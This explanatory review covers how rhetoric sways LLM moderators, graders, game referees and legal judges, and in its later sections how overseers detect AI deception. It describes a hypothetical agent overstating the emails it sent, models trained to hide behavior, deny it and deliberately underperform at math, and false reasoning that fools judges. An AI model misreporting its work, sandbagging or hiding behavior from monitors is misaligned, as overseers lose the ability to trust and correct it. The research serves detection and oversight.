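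Moderation tests usually use a fixed set of posts. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoHarmBench* that such tests overstate how robust a moderator is when writers keep revising their posts.

### Counterspeech mistaken for abuse

A moderator who looks harder for disguised hostility may start to mistake sincere posts for hostile ones. Counterspeech, which argues against hate or misinformation, is especially at risk because it often repeats the words it opposes. A reply might repeat the claim that Jewish people are greedy to explain that it is a medieval stereotype. Philosophers would say the reply mentions the claim without using it.

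*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models distinguished using harmful words from mentioning them. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 8.89% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.21% of replies to misinformation as misinformation. It made these mistakes more than three times as often on replies where, in a separate test, it had also failed to recognize that the writer was only mentioning the harmful words.

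GPT-4 made more errors on replies that contained quotation marks, even though the marks should make it clearer that the writer is quoting language rather than using it. It wrongly flagged 29% of the anti-hate replies with quotation marks and 7% of those without. These percentages fit two of seven replies and six of 83, so they are weak evidence on their own, but replies to misinformation showed the same pattern (25% and 10%). One explanation is that people use quotation marks when they repeat the worst language word for word.

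The model may also have been more likely to wrongly flag polite corrections. "Please" was among the words most associated with wrongly flagged replies to misinformation, while "lying" and "fake" were associated with correctly accepted ones. Many of the polite replies seem to have been about COVID-19 vaccines, so the topic, rather than the politeness, may have caused the errors. Still, a model that accepts corrections only when they express strong disapproval would favor people who sound outraged, including those who are faking it.

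GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included an explanation of the difference between using and mentioning harmful words, examples, and instructions to reason step by step.

| | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Real hate or misinformation caught | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8.9% → 1.6% | 80.0% → 77.6% | 2.2 → 2.9 |
| Misinformation | 10.2% → 4.2% | 92.0% → 89.6% | 2.7 → 3.0 |

Most of the prompts that gave models theories of lying only made them more or less likely to judge text deceptive. This prompt made GPT-4 better at telling the two kinds of text apart, probably because the model only had to detect evidence already in the text. For example, someone who writes that a claim "arises from medieval stereotypes" is openly disagreeing with it.

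Smaller models can do far worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three on HateCheck, a set of short examples written to expose particular weaknesses. Even the best of them, Llama 3, mislabeled 93.75% of the examples that opposed hate, such as one that quotes "I hate gay people" and calls anyone who says it a bigot. The gap between this and GPT-4's 8.89% probably reflects differences in both the models and the tests, since many of the replies Gligorić and colleagues used are longer and repeat the abuse less exactly.

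Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept abusive messages. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on messages in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half of its 144 test messages used a misogynistic slur and half objected to one, and the researchers hid the slurs so that the classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best classifier accepted all 72 objections but missed 14 of the 72 abusive messages. It relied on words of condemnation such as "galat" ("wrong"), which abusive writers could add to evade detection.

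Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that people can also mention harmful words to hide their real intention. The heater reviewer could write, "I can't believe people are saying the owners knowingly sold dangerous heaters to families. Please stop spreading this." This post looks like counterspeech but spreads the accusation. None of these experiments included counterspeech written in bad faith, so the improved prompt might make a model more likely to accept such posts.

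### Reclaimed slurs

When members of a group use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, the surrounding words may not show that the use is friendly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested models on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority in each case determined the label, with about 59% of the slurs considered reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

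The study covers four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and four systems built for moderation. They agreed poorly with the community's judgments, with κ between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative κ, which means less agreement than expected by chance. Without definitions in the prompt, no system was more accurate than a rule that labeled every post reclaimed.

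WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so this doesn't show that it fails at its intended job. But its flags would give a site almost no help in telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones.

Adding definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. For ShieldGemma, another moderation system, adding a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules lowered the estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a general shift toward leniency, though the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the system may also have become slightly better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory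 ones.

The low agreement is partly a result of the experiment's design. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to. The basic prompt didn't tell the models this, so they lacked information that could change the answer. The prompt with definitions included it, so any improvement may have come from this assumption instead of the definitions. The models are also older, and a current frontier model might do better.

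A moderator can't safely assume that people who claim to belong to a group are telling the truth. Whether a slur is being reclaimed depends on who is using it, and an outsider can pose as a member of the group, as employees of the Internet Research Agency did. A model that treated every claim of membership as true would allow abuse from impostors, but ignoring those claims would mean removing posts by real members.

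## Rhetoric aimed at models that grade and decide

A writer who wants something from an LLM judge only needs to change its verdict, not fool it about their feelings or identity. Students, game players and litigants can all add rhetoric unrelated to whether they deserve to win, and several recent experiments measure how well this works.

### Same substance, different rhetoric

Researchers can test the effect of rhetoric without knowing what the writer believed. They rewrite a text to change its rhetoric but not its substance, give both versions to the same judge, and count how often the verdict changes. For the heater review, one version could calmly report a fire and cite a safety test, and the other could report the same fire and test in furious language. A judge deciding whether the heaters are dangerous should give the same answer to both.

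The comparison can still mislead. Some judges change their verdicts when they see the same text again, so researchers need to know how often that happens. A rewrite can also alter the substance by accident, for example by dropping a detail. Average scores can hide changes. If a furious tone helps the writer in ten cases and hurts in ten others, the average may stay the same even though twenty verdicts changed.

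A changed verdict shows that the rhetoric influenced the judge, but neither a changed nor an unchanged verdict shows whether the judge recognized the rhetoric as a tactic. A judge might even lower the grade of a flattering answer because it noticed the flattery.

To measure recognition, researchers would have to ask the judge a separate question, such as whether the writer is trying to sway the decision with something other than evidence. Asking it in a separate conversation would be best, because the question itself could alert the judge to the tactic. A correct answer would identify the tactic but would not show whether the writer was sincere.

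### Appeals to a math grader

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline. GPT-4o wrote deliberately wrong solutions to problems from six math benchmarks, and people checked that each solution had reasoning a grader could follow. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal to the grader. The appeal should not raise the score, because it doesn't correct the solution.

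The table covers four of the judges (two versions of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on the six benchmarks, which gives 24 cases for each appeal.

| Appeal | What the writer does | Cases where the average score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Mentions the effort put in and hopes for fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | Suggests that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% |
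| Identity | Suggests that the judge's own values favor the solution | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | Says that an expert has approved the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Says that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

Pity is the most openly emotional of these appeals, and it lowered the average score in the other 17 cases. The emotion may not be the cause, because the paper's example plea also admits that the solution may have limitations, which gives a judge a reason to look for mistakes.

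The effects are small. A 3.55% rise on a score of 3.6 is about 0.13 points, and the counts include any rise in the average, however slight. The researchers compared each appeal with a solution that had nothing added, so adding any extra sentence could account for part of the change, but not all of it, because different appeals had different effects.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but GPT-4o's results are mixed. Its average score rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Appeals to majority opinion lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. GPT-4o may have recognized these appeals as irrelevant and penalized them, but the experiment didn't test this.

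Combining appeals had a larger effect. The scores given by the smaller Qwen model rose by 6% to 11% when appeals to consistency and identity were used together. When the same model compared two wrong solutions side by side, adding a consistency appeal to one set of solutions also raised that set's share of wins from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins.

### Talking a referee out of a dice roll

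*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as referees. In Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game, players describe what their characters try to do, and a referee called the Keeper decides whether the attempt needs a dice roll. A dangerous climb needs a roll, while a routine action succeeds automatically, so players have a reason to make dangerous actions sound routine.

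The researchers' benchmark, CoC-Seduce, contains 1,152 situations in which the rules call for a roll. Three language models wrote the situations and four versions of the player's statement for each, and experienced players reviewed all of them:

- The plain version only says what the character tries to do.
- The authoritative version claims expertise or sounds confident.
- The pseudo-logical version gives a plausible but irrelevant reason why the action should be easy.
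- The omitting version leaves out or plays down the risk.

Each of the 22 models tested also received a separate description of the true situation and was told to rule strictly by it, so the player's phrasing should have made no difference. The four middle columns below show how often each model failed to require a necessary roll. The last column is lower than their average because it also includes 768 statements about routine actions, on which the models made almost no mistakes.

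| Model | Plain | Authority | Pseudo-logic | Omission | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69% | 5.64% | 3.04% | 2.00% | 2.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87% | 0.87% | 9.42% | 3.30% | 3.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04% | 2.79% | 9.67% | 2.36% | 3.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.39% | 1.91% | 11.83% | 3.65% | 4.02% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.17% | 10.59% | 8.77% | 1.56% | 4.52% |
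| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.17% | 2.17% | 9.03% | 6.42% | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69% | 1.65% | 17.30% | 2.78% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.22% | 9.98% | 9.90% | 2.95% | 5.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.56% | 5.03% | 11.63% | 6.42% | 5.71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.12% | 4.34% | 12.50% | 8.33% | 6.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69% | 18.92% | 11.28% | 1.91% | 7.05% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 4.08% | 5.30% | 16.23% | 7.38% | 7.09% |
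| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.04% | 5.30% | 17.97% | 6.77% | 7.09% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69% | 5.21% | 19.53% | 6.08% | 7.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.30% | 7.47% | 16.75% | 7.99% | 7.65% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09% | 16.67% | 21.70% | 1.39% | 8.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.90% | 10.16% | 22.57% | 10.68% | 10.57% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.56% | 14.15% | 19.53% | 11.55% | 10.88% |
| GPT-5 | 9.90% | 13.28% | 27.52% | 16.23% | 14.34% |
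| GPT-4.1 | 5.03% | 24.65% | 32.12% | 9.81% | 15.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.41% | 25.61% | 23.61% | 15.28% | 16.48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33% | 19.01% | 43.14% | 14.32% | 18.17% |
| Average | 3.63% | 9.58% | 17.05% | 6.78% | 7.95% |

Pseudo-logic raised the failure rate most for 17 of the 22 models. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 8.33% with plain phrasing to 43.14%. Even Claude Sonnet 5, with one of the lowest overall rates, failed about eleven times as often with pseudo-logic as with plain phrasing. When players claimed expertise, Sonnet 5's failure rate did not change, and the two newer Gemini models failed slightly less often.

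A high overall error rate doesn't always mean that rhetoric had a large effect. DeepSeek-R1 made the most mistakes with plain phrasing, so rhetoric explains only part of its poor result. By contrast, Qwen3-235B-Instruct made almost no mistakes with plain phrasing but failed more than a fifth of the time with pseudo-logic.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models, though they based this on two such models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed more often overall than the other version, but pseudo-logic raised its failure rate by less (14 percentage points, compared with almost 22). Reasoning may have made this model less susceptible to pseudo-logic while causing more mistakes of other kinds. Newer models were not reliably better either, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 did better than both.

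Nearly all the mistakes favored the player. On average, the models required an unnecessary roll in only 0.08% of the routine cases, although those cases were meant to be easy.

The failure rate also depends on which model wrote the rhetoric. Models failed on 17.00% of the samples that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, but only 2.11% of those by GPT-5.4. Some of this gap comes from the situations, because Gemini's were harder even when phrased plainly. A low failure rate may mean only that the rhetoric was weak, and real players who kept trying might cause more failures.

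Pseudo-logic is the closest of these styles to disguised adversarial framing, because it presents a self-serving request as a neutral explanation. It also seems to add information about the scene, so a model might accept it as fact without being persuaded by the argument. That would still be a mistake, because the models had instructions to rely on the separate description. The experiment did not test whether the models noticed that the player was trying to avoid a roll.

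### Angry answers and fake citations

Emotional displays can count against the writer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave judges a question and two answers and asked which was better. An earlier project, CALM, had rewritten some of the better answers in an angry, fearful or sad tone and some of the worse answers in a cheerful one. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each rewrite.

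| Judge | Better answer made angry | Better answer made fearful | Better answer made sad | Worse answer made cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 18% | 21% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 9% | 18% | 21% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 14% | 22% | 31% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 9% | 29% | 42% | 98% |

The judges had picked the better answer in 85% to 89% of the original pairs. Few of the changes can therefore have been corrections, and most must have gone against the emotional writer. Making the worse answer cheerful changed little.

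GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 also checked whether the rewrites had changed the substance of the answers. For each kind of emotional rewrite, both models agreed that the substance was unchanged in 83% to 100% of cases. Counting only those rewrites changed the results by at most a few points. The two models could therefore tell that an angry answer had the same content as the original, yet they usually rejected it when acting as judges. Checking was easier because they saw the original and the rewrite together, but the contrast is still a reason to measure recognition and influence separately.

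The effect, which Subramanian calls a bias, is partly reasonable. The judges' instructions put correctness first but also mentioned helpfulness, and someone who asks for help may not want an angry reply. A model grading a customer's complaint might treat anger differently. The result is also compatible with the evidence that expressed emotion was a reason Mistral cited for believing lies. A judge could consider an emotional writer more honest and still prefer a calmer answer.

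Fake citations were more effective. Adding a reference to a book or web address to the worse answer changed 27% to 33% of the four judges' verdicts. Most of these changes presumably favored the answer with the citation, because the judges had usually preferred the other answer before the citation was added. A third set of rewrites added a quotation, but only 6% of them passed the check on substance, so that result is unreliable.

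### Explanations that follow a confident tone

A confident tone, unlike an angry one, can help the writer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. Making one summary more assertive without changing its facts moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward it, depending on the model.

The judges' explanations changed more often than their verdicts. In an automated comparison of wording, between 48% and 67% of the explanations matched the confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues describe this as rationalization, for example when a judge treats certainty as precision. An auditor reading such an explanation would see a reason that sounded relevant and might not suspect that tone had affected the verdict. However, the comparison is a rough measure, and they did not validate it with human readers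 or report confidence intervals.

### Challenging a verdict after the judge has given it

Rhetoric can also come after the first verdict, as when a writer appeals a site's decision to remove a post. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers and then reopened the discussion.

When the researchers asked exactly the same question again, 2 of 200 verdicts changed. None changed after a neutral request to reconsider. But when a challenge favored the answer that the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. The researchers challenged verdicts by expressing doubt, presenting reasons or claiming that outside experts disagreed. Claims about experts were the most effective, reversing 74% of verdicts.

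Challenges were almost as likely to overturn a good verdict as a bad one. On the pairs where human preferences were available, the judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched those preferences and 54% of those that didn't. About two-thirds of the original verdicts had matched, so 64% of the reversals replaced a good verdict with a bad one. The judges had rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 in every case, so the ratings gave no useful warning.

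In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favor without regard to the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the changes did not on balance move toward the favored answer. The published figures imply that judges reversed about 18% of their verdicts when the challenge opposed them and 21% when it supported them. These judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. That doesn't explain why opposing challenges were so much more effective in the first experiment, and Dutta and Moharir do not explain the difference.

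Both judges date from 2024. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests newer models on difficult legal cases. The models first decided a case from the facts alone. They then received an argument for the opposite side, either as if the case were new or as a reply to their verdict. The table shows how often some of the models switched sides.

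| Judge | Case presented as new | Argument sent as a reply to the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 19% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |

The Claude models were far more likely to change their answer when the argument came as a reply, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 was less likely to do so and seemed to stick to its earlier answer. A site could therefore get very different results from an appeals process by switching models, or by asking a model to judge the case without seeing its first decision.

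### Better and worse advocates in court

For their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups of various models then decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, always from different advocates.

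Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocate should let each one win about half the time. For two advocates who meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ cases, the researchers define

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A value of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won. The judges' averages across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won about 58% to 70% of cases. When the advocates were most unevenly matched, the better one won 63% to 91% of cases.

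The experiment did not hold the substance of the arguments fixed, because a better advocate may make better legal points. A good judge should also be open to persuasion, so these figures are not failure rates. The researchers tried to separate content from style by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates lost only because they had missed important points, the summary should have closed the gap. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never significantly.

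In all eight comparisons, an advocate won more often with the summary than without it, although usually by a small margin. Content therefore mattered somewhat. The remaining gap could come from style or from better reasoning about the same points.

A cleaner test reversed the order of the two arguments and changed nothing else. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. The winner changed least often, in 11% of trials, for the two Gemini 3.1 Pro set-ups, but they also departed from their usual verdict in 8% to 11% of trials when they received the facts without arguments. The order mattered so much for the worst judge, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, that its low persuadability score is not evidence of independent judgment. It seems to have had trouble telling which argument was better.

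### How much the remedies help

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Hwang and colleagues told the smaller Qwen model to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. On one benchmark, this reduced the effect of some appeals, including appeals to consistency, but did not help against appeals to identity or reciprocity.

Subramanian warned every judge to ignore claims about grading and not to reward a confident tone by itself. A false note that the worse answer had passed a check reversed only 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts of the four judges in the table on emotional tone. Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, so it apparently treated the note as evidence against the worse answer. But a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts despite the same warning. The study didn't test judges without the warning, so the warning's effect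 is unknown. Emotional tone and fake citations still changed verdicts despite the warning. Stronger models may resist an obvious attempt to influence the grade but still respond to rhetoric that looks like part of the answer.

Asking for more reasoning can make judges more susceptible to rhetoric. With step-by-step instructions, the appeals tended to raise Qwen's scores even more, because its reasoning often repeated the persuasive language. When Tapwal and colleagues told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, the confident tone changed 8% to 14% of verdicts, more than without the instruction. Including fluency in the list may encourage judges to reward style.

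Blind judging hides who wrote a text so that labels can't affect the verdict. That effect can be large. In one test, judges saw false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software. When they learned the true labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts were the same. But the judges were not fair even with the labels hidden, since they almost never called two nearly equal summaries a tie. Blind judging also does nothing about rhetoric in the text itself.

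The most effective remedy in that experiment required judges to write notes supported by quotations, then score the summaries from those notes without adding evidence. Under this procedure, a confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts, though 18% to 26% of explanations still matched the tone. The judges also called 82% to 94% of near-equal pairs a tie when the labels were hidden. A tie is the right answer for such pairs, but a judge that usually declares a tie is hard to push toward either side, so the procedure still needs testing on pairs where one text is clearly better.

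Scoring answers separately may also help. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities instead of text, kept 44% to 70% of its preferences after the emotional rewrites when it scored each answer alone, compared with 7% to 40% when it chose between them. However, it was less accurate on the original answers when it scored them separately (75% instead of 89%).

When a question has one correct answer, a judge can compare each response with a trusted solution. Subramanian tested whether this keeps elaborate writing from misleading the judge. Without a reference solution, Kev-4B's accuracy was 26 points lower when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. With a reference solution, the gap disappeared. The published results don't include emotional rewrites judged this way, and the method works badly for tasks without a single answer. On one set of precise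 instruction-following tasks, Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

For the heater review, the reference could be an independent safety test, which would limit how much the reviewer's fury could affect a ruling on the heaters.

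## Text written by AI systems

Suppose the heater shop asks an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending emails, to warn everyone who bought a heater. When it finishes, the agent writes to the owners:

> I take customer safety very seriously, so I contacted all 40 buyers and made sure each of them understood the risk.

The message displays concern, but its tone is little help in judging it. In the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, Llama's prose tended to read as true even when it retold a made-up story. But unlike readers of the heater review, the owners have a log of what the writer did. If the log contains only 12 emails, the claim about 40 buyers is false.

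The log doesn't show whether the agent was lying. It may have miscounted or treated failed emails as sent. For many purposes this hardly matters, since the owners mainly need to know that 28 buyers have had no warning.

Overseers can sometimes also examine the model that wrote the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its internal activations and search them for signs of lying, as philosophybear did. But developers can train a model to say almost anything about itself, including a false denial, and they may do so by accident. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that express concern for safety, training may make the model express that concern more often without making it any more careful.

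### Wolves posing as villagers

Games with hidden roles are a convenient source of insincere text because each player's real role is on record. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, who know one another and choose a victim each night. During the day, all the players talk and then vote to expel a suspect, so the wolves have to pass as villagers.

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 games that 12 language models played in Chinese. Their main comparison is between ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers. It excludes players with special roles, such as the seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night and is expected to report it.

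Leaving them out matters because a classifier can learn to recognize a role instead of an allegiance. A simple classifier separated the wolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. It separated ordinary villagers from the special roles on their own side with 89.8% accuracy, even though neither group was hiding hostility.

Three people who knew the game then rated 392 statements by ordinary wolves and villagers on six features, each from 0 to 3, without seeing the speakers' roles.

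| Feature | What it means | Wolves minus villagers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation | Too much defensive explanation | +0.417 | 0.274 to 0.560 |
| Trust performance | Presenting oneself as reliable or fair | +0.318 | 0.180 to 0.456 |
| Self-reference | Focusing on oneself | +0.256 | 0.092 to 0.421 |
| Emotional overload | Heavy emotional emphasis | +0.190 | 0.054 to 0.327 |
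| Hollow appeals | Asking for loyalty or trust instead of giving evidence | +0.077 | −0.055 to 0.209 |
| Certainty projection | Confident claims with little basis | −0.048 | −0.125 to 0.030 |

Each number in the third column is a coefficient from a statistical model. It estimates how much higher the raters would score an ordinary wolf's statement than an ordinary villager's statement of the same length by the same language model. For overcompensation, the gap is less than half a point on a 0-to-3 scale. The last two differences are not statistically significant.

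Wolves scored higher on trust performance, which is close to performed sincerity, but nobody checked whether the statements were true or whether the speakers believed them. A wolf can make a true statement, and an innocent villager under suspicion may also explain too much. Wolves and villagers also know and want different things, and either difference could change how they talk. The researchers had kept four of the features partly because language models' scores on them separated the two roles, which made a positive result with human raters more likely.

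Counting words was a misleading measure of emotion. Wolves used more words from a list of emotional intensifiers, but almost all of the difference came from *tai* ("too"). One wolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about the evidence and may not express any feeling. The word counts correlated at only .157 with human ratings of emotion.

The role affected the wording somewhat. The researchers asked six models to write a speech for the same point in a game, once as a villager and once as a wolf instructed to speak like a villager. The wolf speeches used more words expressing certainty. The public conversation was identical, so the difference must have come from the prompt, though the prompt changed both the speaker's identity and its instructions.

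Five LLM judges also tried to identify wolves from single statements. They first saw two labeled statements from each role, taken from other games played by the same model. On 480 statements, half of them by wolves, their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%. These scores measure how well the judges recognized a role, and some of their success may have come from signs of what wolves know or want.

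A more direct test of false-flag denial would use only statements such as "I am a villager", which researchers can check against the game's records. Honest villagers make the same claim, so a judge would have to tell true claims from false ones. Cui and colleagues report only preliminary work on false claims about roles.

### Lie detectors for models

A researcher who wants to test a lie detector on a model first needs the model to lie. The easy way is to write a prompt that instructs the model to lie or pressures it to in some other way. The researcher can also train the model until it gives false answers without being told to, which is closer to what an auditor would worry about.

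In 2026, three researchers tried the same four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- an LLM judge that read the model's written reasoning
- a probe that used the model's activations
- a second probe, which used activations from a follow-up question asking the model whether it had lied
- a classifier that asked the model unrelated questions and used the probabilities it gave to possible answers

Researchers prompted 31 open-weight models to lie about questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging because it suggests that lying becomes easier to distinguish from honesty as models improve.

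For the second kind of lie, the researchers trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. Some inferred the user's gender and used it in their answers, but denied knowing it when asked. Another deliberately did badly at math. The models mentioned the hidden behavior in their written reasoning and also showed it in new situations where nobody had asked about it. This gave the researchers unusually good evidence that the denials were false and that the models internally represented the truth.

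The three detectors that used activations or probabilities did much worse on these models. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies) was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, it fell to 0.65 for the probe with the follow-up question, 0.52 for the other probe and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the classifier based on probabilities.

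Training was probably not the only reason the detectors failed. The two weakest also failed when the researchers used prompts instead of training to produce the same secret about gender, so those two may not work on this type of lie. The probe with the follow-up question did well on the prompted version but badly on the trained one, which is better evidence that training hid the signal the probe relied on.

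The judge that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82 on trained lies. But the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, so this judge had a large advantage. It might fail on a model that never wrote its secret down.

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. A lie that leaves no evidence can't enter the test set, so the tests probably make detection look easier than it is. For many earlier models trained to lie, researchers haven't even shown that the model believes something else. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence without any belief about the sky.

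Asking a model about itself isn't a reliable alternative. Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, falsely admitted to hidden goals or similar behavior on 17% to 27% of yes-or-no questions. A confession from this model would therefore be much weaker evidence than one from the people in Levine's cheating experiments, who rarely confessed to something they hadn't done. Llama 3.3 is an old and fairly weak model, though, and newer ones may answer such questions more accurately.

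### What a judge can tell without looking inside

The research group EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion about probes after entering a competition to detect AI lies in July 2026. The competition used models from three families, some with further training that changed how they lied. Its organizers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave when not pressured to lie.

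EleutherAI's best method without access to internal signals used a small Qwen model as the judge:

1. The judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's final reply.
2. It rewrites that reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis, hedging and filler.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It does this twice, with the two options in a different order each time.

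EleutherAI's method scored an average AUC of 0.926, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding internal signals raised the score only to 0.945. An ordinary LLM judge supplied by the organizers averaged 0.758, but its scores differed widely between the two datasets. It scored about 0.96 on one, which EleutherAI considers too easy, and 0.56 on the other, where EleutherAI's method scored 0.88.

The second step removes much of the performed sincerity before the judge gives its verdict. In the heater agent's message, "I take customer safety very seriously" might disappear, leaving the claim that the agent contacted 40 buyers. The scores cover the whole method, so they don't show how much this step helped.

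Much of the judge's success seems to have come from having factual information. Most of the lies were false answers to factual questions, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. A judge that has the correct information can assume that another language model has it too. This method would help much less with the heater review, because the judge has no independent information about what the shop's owners knew.

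EleutherAI tested this explanation with replies that contained no clues. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. They kept 60 questions that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was therefore false for the questions the model always got right and true for the rest.

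Three LLM judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at detecting false denials, even though the wording was identical. The researchers then set aside the judges' opinions and checked only whether the small Qwen model could answer the question itself, which predicted which denials were false with an AUC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so a question that one model can answer is often one that another can answer too. The judges could thus detect false denials without any clue from the wording, so a good score on this sort of test is poor evidence that lies leave traces in wording.

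The probes were much less consistent. EleutherAI ran five of them on a broad set of deception datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets but fell below chance on at least one, giving deceptive text lower deception scores than honest text. The probe that philosophybear trained on claims of liking people reversed in the same way when tested on claims of disliking them. EleutherAI suggests that probes find real signals whose meaning changes with the situation. If so, an overseer would need to know what kind of lie to expect before interpreting a probe's scores.

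Current tests also leave out some forms of deception that matter for agents. Suppose the heater agent had written, "I have emailed buyers about the risk." This would be true after 12 emails, but it could lead the owners to believe that every buyer had been warned. A judge that checked each factual claim would find nothing false. EleutherAI warns that omissions and distorted reports of this kind are harder to label and detect, particularly in long tasks.

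### Written reasoning as testimony

A model's written reasoning may give an overseer evidence of a plan that no log of actions would show, but it may also be incomplete or wrong.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much judges rely on agents' written reasoning when they also have other evidence. The study altered only this reasoning in 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The actions and screenshots stayed the same, so failed tasks were still failures. With the altered reasoning, the rate at which judges called failed tasks successful rose by up to 90%.

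The judges had the screenshots that contradicted the reasoning, so giving a judge the record doesn't ensure that it will use it. Warning judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When judges became better at resisting false reasoning, they often recognized fewer of the tasks that had really succeeded. Rhetoric has similar effects on models that grade essays or legal arguments, but here the judges already had the evidence needed to reject the false account.

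*Gaming the Judge* therefore recommends that judges verify an agent's claims against observable evidence. For the heater shop, the safest check might be a short program instead of a language model. The program would compare the list of buyers with the addresses in the email log, so nothing the agent wrote about its concern for safety would affect the result. Someone would still have to read the emails to judge, for example, whether they explained the danger clearly.

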